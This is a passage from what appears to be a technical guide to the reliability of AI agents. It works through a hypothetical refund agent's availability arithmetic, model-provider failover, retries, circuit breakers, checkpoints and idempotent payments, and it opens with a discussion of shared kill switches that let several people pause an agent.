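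Even an obedient agent can cause problems if it keeps following instructions after the reasons for them are gone. Hu and Long's project imagines agents that carry out people's wishes after death. They mention Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* survived because Brod refused, whereas a faithful machine would have burned it. For a similar reason, English common law long limited how many years the dead could control property through trusts.

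According to *Trustless Autonomy*, a kill switch defeats the purpose of a decentralised agent because it restores central control. This is true if one company holds the switch, but several people can share it. One developer in the study described a system in which a single key, a group of keyholders or a vote governs an agent's updates and execution. Another participant suggested a group that could jointly freeze an agent. If pausing an agent takes any three of five independent people, no one person can pause it out of malice or under pressure. If each person is reachable 90% of the time, at least three will be reachable about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single keyholder.

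A group of keyholders takes longer to pause an agent than one person would, and its members may be less independent than they seemed. A pause also can't recover a payment that the blockchain has already confirmed. The agent therefore needs limits that work without human action. Hu and Rong favour building such limits into the infrastructure, provided the people affected can see and contest them, since whoever writes the rules also gains power. A smart contract could, for instance, refuse to release more than $500 an hour. If the keyholders then took four hours to agree on a pause, a faulty agent could waste at most $2,000.

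## Calculating the availability of the whole system

The retailer knows which components can stop the refund agent, and it has the published availability figures for two model APIs. From these it can estimate how many hours a year the agent will be unable to pay refunds, and compare the cost of those hours with the cost of avoiding them. Some of the inputs are guesses, and a few of these affect the result much more than others.

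### Components in series

Suppose a system needs both A and B. If A works 99% of the time, and B works 99% of the time whether or not A is working, both work at once for 99% of 99% of the time, or 98.01%. Every further component that the system needs multiplies the result again. Engineers say that such components are in series:

availability of the system = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

For the model, the retailer uses the 99.5% availability that Anthropic reported for its API in early September 2026. This figure covers both the provider's service and its cloud, because customers see errors if either fails. The retailer has no figures for the login service, mail connector, order database and payments API, so it assumes 99.9% for each. To keep the example simple, it assumes the parts it runs itself (the gateway, certificate and servers) never fail.

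0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.9910

The agent can pay refunds 99.10% of the time, so it is down for about 79 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The model accounts for 43.8 of those hours and each of the other components for about 8.8. Adding the components' downtime gives almost the same answer as multiplying their availabilities, as long as each is rarely down.

The sum is also the worst case, because when outages overlap, the agent loses those hours only once. This would have happened in November 2026, when Claude's API failed during the Microsoft email outage. The agent must be down for at least the model's 43.8 hours and at most 78.8, so the estimate for a series doesn't depend much on whether the components fail independently.

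The result depends more on the assumed 99.9% availability. The Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours, which is more than two and a half years of the downtime assumed for the mail connector. Including that outage, the agent's total downtime for 2026 would be about 94 hours.

If a component has no published availability figure, the retailer can calculate one from its own log. AWS's *Availability* gives the example of a component that fails every 150 days and takes an hour to recover. Dividing the 3,600 working hours by 3,601, which adds the hour of repair, gives an availability of 99.97%. This is exact only if the 150 days exclude repair time. If they run from the start of one failure to the start of the next, they include the repair, and the component works for 3,599 hours out of 3,600. The difference is negligible here but not for a component that is often broken.

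The same arithmetic can be used to work out how available each component must be to meet a target. ACM Queue (2017) describes a rule of thumb at Google called the "rule of the extra 9": each critical dependency should offer one more nine than the service that needs it. For a refund agent with a target of 99.9%, every component would need 99.99%, and none of the five comes close to that.

### Alternatives and the beta factor

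If a second provider fails independently of the first, the retailer can multiply their unavailabilities (the share of time each is down) to find the share of time both are down at once. OpenAI's APIs were available 99.94% of the time in the same September figures, so both providers would be down 0.5% × 0.06%, or 0.0003%, of the time. That is about 1.6 minutes a year, compared with 43.8 hours for the first provider alone.

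Few engineers would believe the 1.6 minutes. Marc Brooker (2023), who writes about distributed systems, shows how quickly the benefit of spare components shrinks when they share something. If N servers each have availability A and all stand in one data centre with availability D, the availability of the group is

D × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ)

Two servers with 99% availability each would be down together for 53 minutes a year if they failed independently. If both are in the same data centre, which has 99.9% availability, they are down together for 9.6 hours a year. Adding a third server there reduces that only to 8.8 hours, because the data centre itself is down for that long.

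The retailer can't write such a formula for its two model providers, since it doesn't know what they share. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear, railway and process industries use widely, requires less information. It divides a component's failures into those that stop only that component and those whose cause also stops the alternative. The second group's share of all the component's failures is the beta factor, β. Engineers usually apply the model to identical components. Here one provider has much less downtime than the other, and the shared downtime can't exceed the better provider's total, so the retailer applies β to that total.

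Suppose β is 10%:

1. The better provider is down 0.06% of the time. A tenth of that, 0.006%, is shared, which comes to 31.5 minutes a year.
2. The providers' separate downtime is then 0.054% and 0.494%. Multiplying these gives another 1.4 minutes.
3. The pair is down for about 33 minutes a year.

Shared causes account for nearly all of the 33 minutes, and that result depends on an assumed β of 10%. The safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β from a system's design and operation, but the checklist is meant for industrial equipment. The outage records are too sparse to narrow the estimate much. In Chu and colleagues' data, Anthropic's API had outages on 25 days, and the other company's API also had an outage on one of them. Even if that overlap had a shared cause, the true β could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%.

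*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a newer, larger registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers since January 2025, but 95% of model companies' status reports give no root cause. Among the developer-facing disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier. This figure can't be used as β, because the competitor may use a different cloud, and companies may be more willing to explain failures that another company caused.

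Some shared causes wouldn't appear on any dependency map. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine large incidents between 12 and 17 November 2026, including ones at Microsoft and Anthropic. Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. If many companies install urgent security fixes in the same week, providers with nothing else in common can fail together. So far, though, the blog cites explicit reporting of a link to vulnerability fixes only for the NSA's own incident.

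Fortunately, the refund agent's total is not very sensitive to β:

| Assumed β | Both model providers down, per year | Whole agent down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 minutes | 35.0 hours |
| 10% | 33 minutes | 35.5 hours |
| 50% | 2.6 hours | 37.6 hours |
| 100% | 5.3 hours | 40.2 hours |

The second provider prevents between 38 and 44 hours of downtime a year, whatever β is. The other four components now cause 35 hours of downtime between them, so further work on the model supply would do little to reduce the total. If β is 10%, a third model provider could save at most half an hour.

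Reliable switching by the gateway may matter more than β. Three of Brooker's (2019) four conditions for redundancy to improve availability are that the system can run in a degraded mode, return to full redundancy afterwards, and reliably detect which components are healthy. If the refund agent's gateway fails to detect 5% of the first provider's downtime, the agent loses 2.2 hours a year, four times as much as it loses to shared causes at a β of 10%.

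Brooker's remaining condition is that the added complexity must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it. Suppose a company without a gateway buys one with 99.9% availability so that it can use two providers. The gateway adds 8.8 hours of downtime a year. That is worthwhile if the company's current provider has 99.5% availability, but if the provider has 99.94%, the gateway adds more downtime than a second provider could prevent.

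### Long tasks

Availability alone doesn't give the chance that an outage will start before an eight-hour task ends.

Suppose outages start at random, on average once every 100 hours. In any one minute, the chance that none starts is very nearly 1 − 1/6,000. The chance of getting through 480 minutes is that number multiplied by itself 480 times. With ever shorter intervals, the product approaches e^(−8/100), where e is about 2.718. The chance of an interruption is therefore

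1 − e^(−t/M)

for a task of t hours and an average of M hours between the starts of outages. For eight hours it is 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7%. For a five-minute refund it is less than one in a thousand.

The 100 hours is also an assumption. In Wu's registry, Anthropic had 303 developer-facing disruptions of between one and 24 hours up to late October 2026, or one every 53 hours. OpenAI had 175, or one every 91 hours. At those rates, a disruption would interrupt an eight-hour task 14% of the time with Anthropic and 8.4% of the time with OpenAI. Many of these disruptions affected only some models or customers, so the percentages are too high for any one agent, but the counts also omit disruptions shorter than an hour. OpenAI's disruptions lasted longer, averaging 5.1 hours against Anthropic's 2.8, so an agent using OpenAI's models would restart less often but wait longer each time.

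A checkpoint, a saved record from which a task can resume, reduces the work lost to an interruption but doesn't change the chance of one. Without checkpoints, an agent that starts again after every outage needs on average M × (e^(t/M) − 1) hours of work to finish, excluding time spent waiting for repairs, where M is the mean number of working hours between outages and t is the number of hours the task takes without interruption. With hourly checkpoints, the same formula applies to each hour separately.

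| Length of task | Chance of an interruption | Work repeated on average, no checkpoints | Work repeated on average, hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 8 hours | 7.7% | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 24 hours | 21% | 3.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 72 hours | 51% | 33 hours | 22 minutes |

Checkpoints save only 18 minutes on average for an eight-hour task, though many runs would lose nothing without them and a few would lose half a day. They are close to essential for a three-day task.

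How often an agent should save depends on how long saving takes. If a checkpoint takes c hours and the agent saves every s hours, it spends c/s of its time saving and loses about s/(2M) to repeated work. The total time lost is smallest when s is the square root of 2cM. The best interval is about 1.8 hours for a checkpoint that takes a minute and about 14 minutes for one that takes a second. Chu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own figures and recommend infrequent checkpoints for services that depend on language models. This advice concerns lost computing time, and an agent that moves money has a stronger reason to save before and after each payment.

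### What an hour of downtime costs

Ranganathan and colleagues list lost revenue, higher support costs and damage to reputation among the consequences of incidents like these. Refunds bring in no revenue, so the retailer starts with support costs. It handles 20,000 refunds a month, or about 27 an hour. It assumes that refunds wait during an outage, that one in four waiting customers writes again, and that each extra message takes six minutes of staff time at $25 an hour. An hour of downtime then costs about $17, and the 79 hours a year cost about $1,350.

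The costs of the remedies below are also invented.

| Single point | Hours down per year | Cost of ordinary outages | Possible remedy | Yearly cost of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 43.8 | $750 | Second provider, tested monthly | $1,000 |
| Login service | 8.8 | $150 | Renew tokens halfway through their life | Almost nothing |
| Mail connector | 8.8 | $150 | Web form for refund requests | $500 |
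| Order database | 8.8 | $150 | Second live copy | $600 |
| Payments API | 8.8 | $150 | Second payments company | $10,000 |

The retailer should change the token setting first because doing so costs almost nothing, even though it helps only with short login failures. The model is the next candidate because it causes the most downtime, but a second provider would cost more than the roughly $740 a year it would save in ordinary outages.

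The availability figures leave out the risk that the first provider closes the retailer's account without notice, and this risk tips the decision. An unprepared switch would take two weeks, and staff would have to process about 9,200 refunds by hand for $23,000. If the chance of this is more than about 1% a year, the second provider pays for itself. Nobody can measure a probability that small for one customer, but after the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5, 1% doesn't seem a high estimate. The retailer should buy the backup and accept the other three single points of failure for now. It should still have a manual procedure for each, since the payments company could also close the retailer's account.

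This is the reasoning behind Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, which aims to make a service "reliable enough, but no more reliable than it needs to be". Google's engineers decide how reliable is enough with the people responsible for the product. AWS's typical availability targets are 99% for batch jobs, 99.95% for online shops and 99.999% for cash machines. The refund agent already meets the target for batch jobs. If an agent instead approved purchases at a checkout, and an hour of downtime cost $1,000, each component with 99.9% availability would lose almost $8,800 a year, and the second copy of the database would clearly be worth buying.

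A constant cost per hour is too simple for long outages. An availability of 99.5% could mean 44 separate one-hour outages in a year or a single outage of 44 hours. The one-hour outages might cost the retailer almost nothing, because hardly anyone complains about a refund that arrives an hour late, while the 44-hour outage would bring many complaints.

Work delayed by an outage may also take days to recover. Wu examined people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain, many of whom presumably use AI coding tools. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell by a third. It was also a third below normal two days later, then rose above normal the next day, though that rise could be chance. Over four days, the shortfall equaled about 60% of a normal day's releases, with a margin of error from almost zero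 to 120%. Programs already in use kept trading as usual because they didn't call a model while they ran. Only development depended on the model, so development and trading would need separate availability estimates.

### Errors in the estimate

The calculation treats every hour alike, but incidents at the large providers are most common during American working hours. Suppose an agent works only in office hours, about 2,080 a year, and half of the model's 43.8 hours of downtime fall within them. The model is then available for 98.9% of the agent's working hours, not 99.5%. The retailer can correct for this by counting failed requests instead of lost minutes, which gives busy hours more weight than quiet ones.

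Outages also cluster, whereas the interruption formula treats them as random. Anthropic's incidents up to August 2024 began 5.2 days apart on average. If they had been random, about 17% would have begun within a day of the previous one, but 35% did. The formula therefore underestimates the risk for an agent that restarts a long task just after an outage, and probably overestimates it for one that starts after a quiet week. The incident rate also changes from month to month. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's status page in July 2026 and 19 in August.

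A larger error can come from the availability figures themselves. In Wu's registry, developer-facing disruptions at OpenAI add up to 887 hours, or 5.6% of the period, while the company's own figure for its APIs in September implies downtime of 0.06%. Wu counts each disruption at full length, even if it affected one product or a small share of customers. The company's figure averages over all customers. Anthropic's disruptions add up to 5.2% of the period. If a customer were affected by every disruption at both companies, an independent pair would be down for about 25 hours a year instead of 1.6 minutes. Most customers will be much closer to the lower figure.

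AWS's *Availability with dependencies* says that published figures are estimates, not guarantees, that services often do better than they promise, and that some dependencies, such as internet routing, have no figure. The retailer should therefore run the calculation twice, once with pessimistic values for its guesses and once with optimistic ones. The agent with one provider would be down for 47 hours a year if the four assumed components were at 99.99%, and for 217 hours if they were at 99.5%. The model is by far the worst component in the first case but no worse than the others in the second. Measuring the four components is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of β.

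These figures don't account for answers that arrive late or wrong. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured companies that host open-weight models and found that fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts and almost 5% at others. A refund needs four model calls, so if slow responses are independent, about 1% of refunds would include a slow response at the first group of hosts and 19% at the second. Some hosts also returned error messages under a status code that means success, which a simple monitor would count as working time. *FailureAtlas* reports that the most severe failures in its catalogue behave this way and pass every standard health check. The catalogue has only five entries and was written by employees of a company in the gateway business, so it can't establish how common such failures are.

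Wrong decisions don't have to be common to cost more than downtime. Suppose an unnoticed fault makes the refund agent wrongly approve 1% of its cases for a month, during which its availability is 100%. If the average refund is $40, the retailer pays out $8,000 that it didn't owe, about six times the yearly cost of all the agent's ordinary outages.

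## Switching models and resuming interrupted work

The hypothetical retailer has decided to pay for a second model provider, mainly because the first could close the retailer's account without notice. A second provider is one of six ways to keep an agent working when calls to a model fail. The table lists all six in order of effort, with costs for the refund agent.

| Alternative | Failures it covers | Cost | What stays central |
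|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | Errors that last seconds | Almost nothing | Everything |
| The same model through another cloud | An outage or closed account at the provider's own API | A second contract and key | The model and its developer |
| Another provider's model | Outages, retirement, price rises, closed accounts | $1,000 a year | The gateway, and any site or government the providers share |
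| Self-hosted open-weight model | Anything a model provider does | $17,500 a year for one rented GPU | The GPU, its host and whoever maintains it |
| Fixed rules without a model | Any loss of models | Some wrong refunds | Order database and payments API |
| Staff | Any loss of models, and wrong answers | $2.50 per refund | Login service, order database and payments API |

### Timeouts and retries

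The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* names three tools that keep small failures from growing into complete outages. A timeout limits how long software waits for a response, a retry repeats the call, and backoff is a delay before the retry.

A timeout that is too short cuts off calls that would have succeeded. According to Nextpoint's *Article Review*, Amazon chooses an acceptable rate of such mistakes, for example 0.1%, and sets the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of calls finish. If that time is 40 seconds for the refund agent's model, the gateway will wrongly abandon one call in a thousand, or about one in every 250 refunds. Opening the connection needs a separate timeout.

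After a failure, the gateway follows these steps:

1. It checks the error. A timeout or a code 429, 500 or 503 may be temporary. A 401 (wrong key) or a 404 (retired model) will probably recur, so the gateway goes straight to the next alternative.
2. It waits for a random time between zero and one second, then repeats the call.
3. After each further failure, it doubles the longest possible wait, to two seconds and then four.
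4. When it has used up its attempts, it turns to the next alternative.

The growing delay between retries gives an overloaded provider time to recover. Randomizing the delay, which engineers call jitter, keeps clients from all retrying at the same time. If 1,000 agents lose their connections at the same instant and all wait exactly four seconds, the provider receives 1,000 calls at once. If each waits a random time of up to four seconds, the provider receives about 250 calls per second. AWS's client software retries only errors that are plausibly temporary. AWS's *Retry behavior* also describes a quota that limits the total number of retries a client can make.

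Retries multiply when several layers each retry. The default in AWS's *Retries* is three attempts per call. Suppose the refund agent's harness, its gateway and the library that contacts the provider each make three attempts. During an outage, the harness calls the gateway three times, each gateway call leads to three library calls, and each library call leads to three calls to the provider, so one step of one refund produces 27 calls to the provider. If each call reaches the 40-second limit, the agent takes at least 18 minutes to give up.

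AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level. In the refund agent, that level should be the gateway, because it can also switch to a substitute model.

### Circuit breakers

In a long outage, retries delay every task before it reaches the substitute. A circuit breaker avoids this by stopping calls to a failing service for a while. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go to the main provider, and the breaker counts failures.
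- Open: too many calls have failed, so every call goes to the substitute.
- Half-open: after a set time, a few calls go to the main provider as a test. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If they fail, it opens again.

Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes the gateway used by Agentforce, the company's platform for business agents. The gateway uses OpenAI's API and keeps the same model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a backup. If a single request fails with a 401, 403, 404 or any code in the 500s, the gateway can repeat it on Azure. If at least 40% of the OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, a circuit breaker sends all traffic to Azure. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered.

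Salesforce's gateway also sends a second model call in parallel if the first takes too long, then uses whichever response arrives first and cancels the other call. This is safe for model calls because a model's output changes nothing until the harness acts on it, whereas two parallel payment requests could pay a customer twice.

Salesforce claims 99.99% availability for Agentforce, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but its account is an advertisement and doesn't explain how it measured this. The design should work well when a fault affects only OpenAI's own API. It would help less if the model itself were faulty, if both companies retired it or if a government restricted it.

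Buying the same model from a second seller is the simplest form of failover because the retailer has to do little new testing. There is weak evidence that Claude remained available through other clouds when Anthropic's API failed in November 2026. The two sellers may offer different features and limits, so the retailer should at least run its past claims through both.

The retailer shouldn't copy Salesforce's threshold. The refund agent makes about 110 model calls an hour, or fewer than two a minute, so a single failure can push the failure rate above 40%. If it made two calls every minute and 1% failed at random, the breaker would open about every 50 minutes and send more than a quarter of the work to the substitute. A better rule is to open the breaker when four of the last ten calls have failed. With a 1% failure rate, the chance of four failures in any ten calls is about two in a million,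 but in a complete outage the breaker would still open after about two minutes.

### When everyone switches at once

The Microsoft email outage spread because failing servers passed their traffic to the others, a pattern that Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes. Competing model providers can overload each other in the same way if enough customers use one as a backup for another. Some users suspected this had happened on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT failed after Claude and Grok.

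Suppose provider A serves 60 requests a second and provider B serves 40, with capacity for 50. A fails, and half of its traffic moves to B, which now receives 70 requests a second and has to reject 20. If customers try each request up to three times and B rejects calls at random, retries more than double B's traffic, to almost 147 calls a second, but B still completes only 50. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that retries can turn even low error rates into much higher traffic.

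The retailer can't control what B's other customers do, but it can check that its own rate limit at B is high enough for all its refunds. It can also send a few cases to B every day, which would reveal an expired key or a lowered limit before an outage. Waiting is often the best choice for work that isn't urgent, and an hour's delay costs the retailer only about $17.

### What breaks when the model changes

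A different provider's model may not be able to continue a task that the first model began. Some differences cause an immediate error, while others only change what the new model decides.

| What differs | What can go wrong in a refund | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the prompt | The second model interprets "recent order" more loosely | Write and test a prompt for each model |
| Tool-call format | The API rejects the conversation history | Store the history in a neutral format and translate it |
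| Context length | A long complaint doesn't fit | Shorten the history before switching |
| Cached text | The first call is slower and costs more | Allow for this in time limits and budgets |
| Hidden reasoning | The second model receives a decision without the reasons for it | Save a short explanation with each decision |
| Refusals | The second model won't process a claim that describes an injury | Send the case to staff |

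Providers usually charge less to reuse cached text, which is the part of a conversation they have already processed and stored. A new provider has to process the whole history and charges full price for it.

If the gateway treats a refusal as a failure, it will send the request to other models until one accepts, which leaves the system with only the safeguards of its most permissive model. A substitute model may also be easier for fraudsters to manipulate, so the retailer should test it on fraudulent claims as well as honest ones.

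### How much quality a switch costs

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared that last reply with the one the second model gave when it had also written all the earlier replies. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

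In one benchmark, users added instructions over three turns, and the final reply had to satisfy all of them. Switching from GPT-5 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the success rate by 7.6 percentage points. The reverse switch raised it by 9.6 points, and switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 nano raised it by 13.1. Switching had a statistically significant effect for 18 of the 72 model pairs, when chance alone would produce about four. In the other benchmark, which asked questions about a passage of text, the second model sometimes kept the first one's interpretation even though the passage was still available.

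A retailer that tests only the switch to its backup model therefore can't assume that switching back is safe. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the substitute before relying on it, recording which model wrote each reply, and monitoring the first replies after a switch.

Longer tasks can lose more. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied switches between a weaker and a stronger model on 500 software-repair tasks. Across 58,000 runs, they varied when the switch happened and what the second model received. It always received the edited files, along with the full history, a summary or nothing else. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The Claude models are Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT models are GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol.

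| Method | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch with edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

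The history of a weaker model's work seems to hinder a stronger model that takes over, while a weaker model benefits from the history of a stronger one. When switching from Haiku to Opus, starting from scratch solved 79.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned work, while continuing with the full history solved 69.2% at $1.61.

*AgentBaton* (2026) similarly found that when a more capable model took over, it usually did better with the history in a separate log file than in its context. When a cheaper model took over, the best format depended on which model it replaced. One possible reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the next model has less of it to work from.

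These results come mostly from coding, and they depend on the task. In a test of web research, Ganz and colleagues found that switching to the stronger GPT model with the full history recovered 96% of the difference in quality. Both models came from the same company, but an outage may force a switch between companies. The safest inference is that short tasks should finish on one model or start again on another. However, a restarted refund task can't discard a payment already made the way a restarted coding task can discard its files.

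### Different models, same mistakes

A second model can also check the first one's decisions, but only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%.

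Neither of those agreement rates gives the chance that two models fail on the same case. Two studies of AI-written programs come closer to measuring this. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

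Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. They had coding agents write 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Even so, a majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

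Correlated mistakes matter little when the retailer only needs a substitute during an outage, since a backup that gets the same claims wrong is no worse than the original. They matter much more when the second model is supposed to catch the first one's errors. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the retailer's rules don't define "damaged on arrival", clarifying them may prevent more mistakes than adding another model.

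### Running an open-weight model

If the retailer runs an open-weight model itself, no model provider can retire it or close the account, but the retailer then has to do the provider's work. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. Crashes made up 61.1% of them, and incorrect behaviour, mostly garbled, repetitive or otherwise poor output, made up 33.9%. The rest were hangs and slow performance.

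About 45% of the failures came from the environment, such as incompatible software libraries, too little memory or faulty communication between GPUs. Another 25.4% came from users' settings and commands. The models were rarely the main problem. In one case, a model ran six to seven times more slowly inside a software container than directly on the same machine. The causes were similar for all three model families, so a company that keeps both a Llama and a Qwen model on one server could lose both to the same faulty library.

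Like the bug reports from multi-agent systems, these reports can't give a failure rate. They include problems with further training, and some of the software has surely improved since. Many of the crashes happened during setup. These crashes would do the retailer little harm if it set the model up in advance, but a lot if it first tried to do so during an outage.

At an assumed $2 an hour, running one GPU all year costs about $17,500, compared with $3,600 for GPT-6.1 Terra. One GPU may also be too small for a model of similar quality. Renting a GPU only when needed is cheaper, but other companies may want the same GPUs during a large outage. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that already runs GPUs or has to keep its data on its own machines.

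### Working without a model

Some of the agent's work doesn't need a model. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends falling back to simpler methods, such as keyword search when AI search fails, and notifying the user. In an older example from Google, Google Search searches a smaller part of its index when it is overloaded.

The retailer could ask customers to enter their order number and reason in a web form. Ordinary code could then pay immediately if the order cost less than $30, arrived within the last 30 days and came from a customer with no other refund that year. The code can't judge a photograph, so it will pay some false claims, and the retailer should cap the total it pays each day. If the rule covers 40% of claims, about 16 an hour remain for staff. Handling those at six minutes each takes two employees instead of the three needed for all 27.

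People are the most flexible substitute and the only one in the table that can reliably notice when a model has been giving wrong answers. They need their own access to the order database and the payments system, regular practice, and a list of the refunds that the agent has already paid.

### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose the agent sends the payments API a request to refund $40 for a cracked kettle, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the harness repeats the request, the customer may get two refunds, and if it moves on, they may get none.

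The harness can avoid both mistakes with a checkpoint, an idempotency key and a check before it acts again:

1. Before it requests the payment, the harness saves the order number, the item, the amount and the status "started".
2. It sends the request with an idempotency key, a code that stays the same however often the harness requests this refund. The payments company stores the key with the result and returns that result if the same key arrives again.
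3. When the confirmation arrives, the harness changes the status to "paid".
4. After an interruption, the harness looks for refunds marked "started" and asks the payments company about each key. If the company has paid, the harness updates its record. If the company has no record of the key, the harness repeats the request with the same key. If the outcome remains unclear, the case goes to staff.

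The harness has to reuse the key even when the company reports no payment, because the original request could still arrive. Keys may also expire. If the company deletes them after 24 hours, repeating the request after a two-day outage could result in a second payment, so the harness should first look for a payment under the order number.

Switching models also risks paying a refund twice. Suppose the first model decided to refund $40, but its substitute decides on $38 because it interprets the shipping rule differently. If the key depends on the amount, the payments company will treat these as separate refunds and pay both. The harness should therefore create the key in ordinary code from the order and item, and resume from the saved decision rather than ask the new model to decide again.

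An email usually has no idempotency key, but the harness can search the sent messages for the case number before it sends another. If the search fails, sending the email again is reasonable because a duplicate is a small nuisance, but it isn't reasonable to repeat a payment without a key.

### Preventing duplicates and recovering

Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each of these safeguards contributes. Xu built a harness that added alerts, updated tickets and changed case statuses in a test database, then interrupted it with ten kinds of fault and kept a separate record of what had really happened. To keep the inputs the same, Xu reused 96 saved model responses from 24 constructed cases. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the counts in the main comparisons were identical.

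| Version of the harness | Repeated actions | Completed actions with no final record | Uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions, each | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| All safeguards | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Without the log of actions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without the check after a crash | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The totals differ because each comparison used different faults. The last row explains the paper's title: idempotency prevented every duplicate, but without the check, the harness could not establish, for any interrupted action, whether it had taken place. The refund agent would not pay anyone twice, but the retailer wouldn't know which interrupted refunds had gone through. The full version recovered in all 300 trials, compared with 200 of 300 without the log.

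A later set of trials on lost and delayed responses gave similar results. Each simpler version repeated 66 of 100 actions, and the full version repeated none. The other 34 actions were changes that the database accepted only from a particular earlier status, which prevented repeats. A payments system that rejects refunds for already refunded orders would give the same protection.

On Linux, the harness ran 42 actions a second with the safeguards, compared with 319 for the simplest version. That slowdown might matter to a stock exchange, but not to an agent that pays 27 refunds an hour. When Xu prevented the full version from saving evidence of its actions, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as complete without a record.

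The study is a preprint by one author who built both the harness and the database, and the code and data aren't public. The Windows and Linux trials used the same inputs, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. The version without the log also lacked several related features, so the effect could come from any of them. The counts show how particular safeguards work under deliberate faults, but not how often a real payments company would pay twice.

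### Undoing a completed step

Some interrupted tasks can't continue, for example because the item is out of stock or a manager has cancelled the case. The harness then needs compensating actions, which reverse the effects of earlier steps. If the agent has reserved a replacement kettle and the customer then chooses a refund, the compensating action is to release the kettle. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name "sagas".

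Some steps can't be fully reversed. The retailer can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer has already read the first one. It can ask for a duplicate refund back, but the customer may refuse. The agent should therefore do the easily reversible steps first and pay as late as possible. A compensating action can also fail halfway, so it needs its own saved record and key.

### Whether a second model is worth the complexity

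Thoughtworks calls automatic failover between different models potentially problematic because it adds complexity and requires continual tests of every model that might take over. The retailer would have to maintain two prompts, a translator for conversation histories and switching rules that it rarely uses. The gateway can also fail, and the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM showed that one compromised gateway package can expose the keys to both providers.

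The objection is strongest against switching models automatically mid-task. That requires the most code, and the studies by Khraishi, Ganz and their colleagues found that it can change the result. The objection is much weaker against keeping a tested second model ready for a closed account or a withdrawn model, since waiting won't help in either case. A direct link to the main provider limits the damage if the gateway fails.

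A fairly simple arrangement is enough for the refund agent. The gateway makes up to three attempts, then automatically tries the same model through another cloud. If that fails too, the refunds wait. If the problem looks likely to last, the head of customer service can move new cases to the other provider's model. Unfinished cases restart on that model only if no payment has begun. Ordinary code settles the rest from the saved records.

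Automatic switching to another provider's model is easier to justify for a voice agent, because it can't keep a caller waiting for an hour. An agent several hours into a coding task could wait for its original model, or restart on another if little work would be lost. If neither is practical, it should switch mid-task and pass the new model the kind of history that worked best in tests of switching between those two models.

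## Testing an agent by injecting faults

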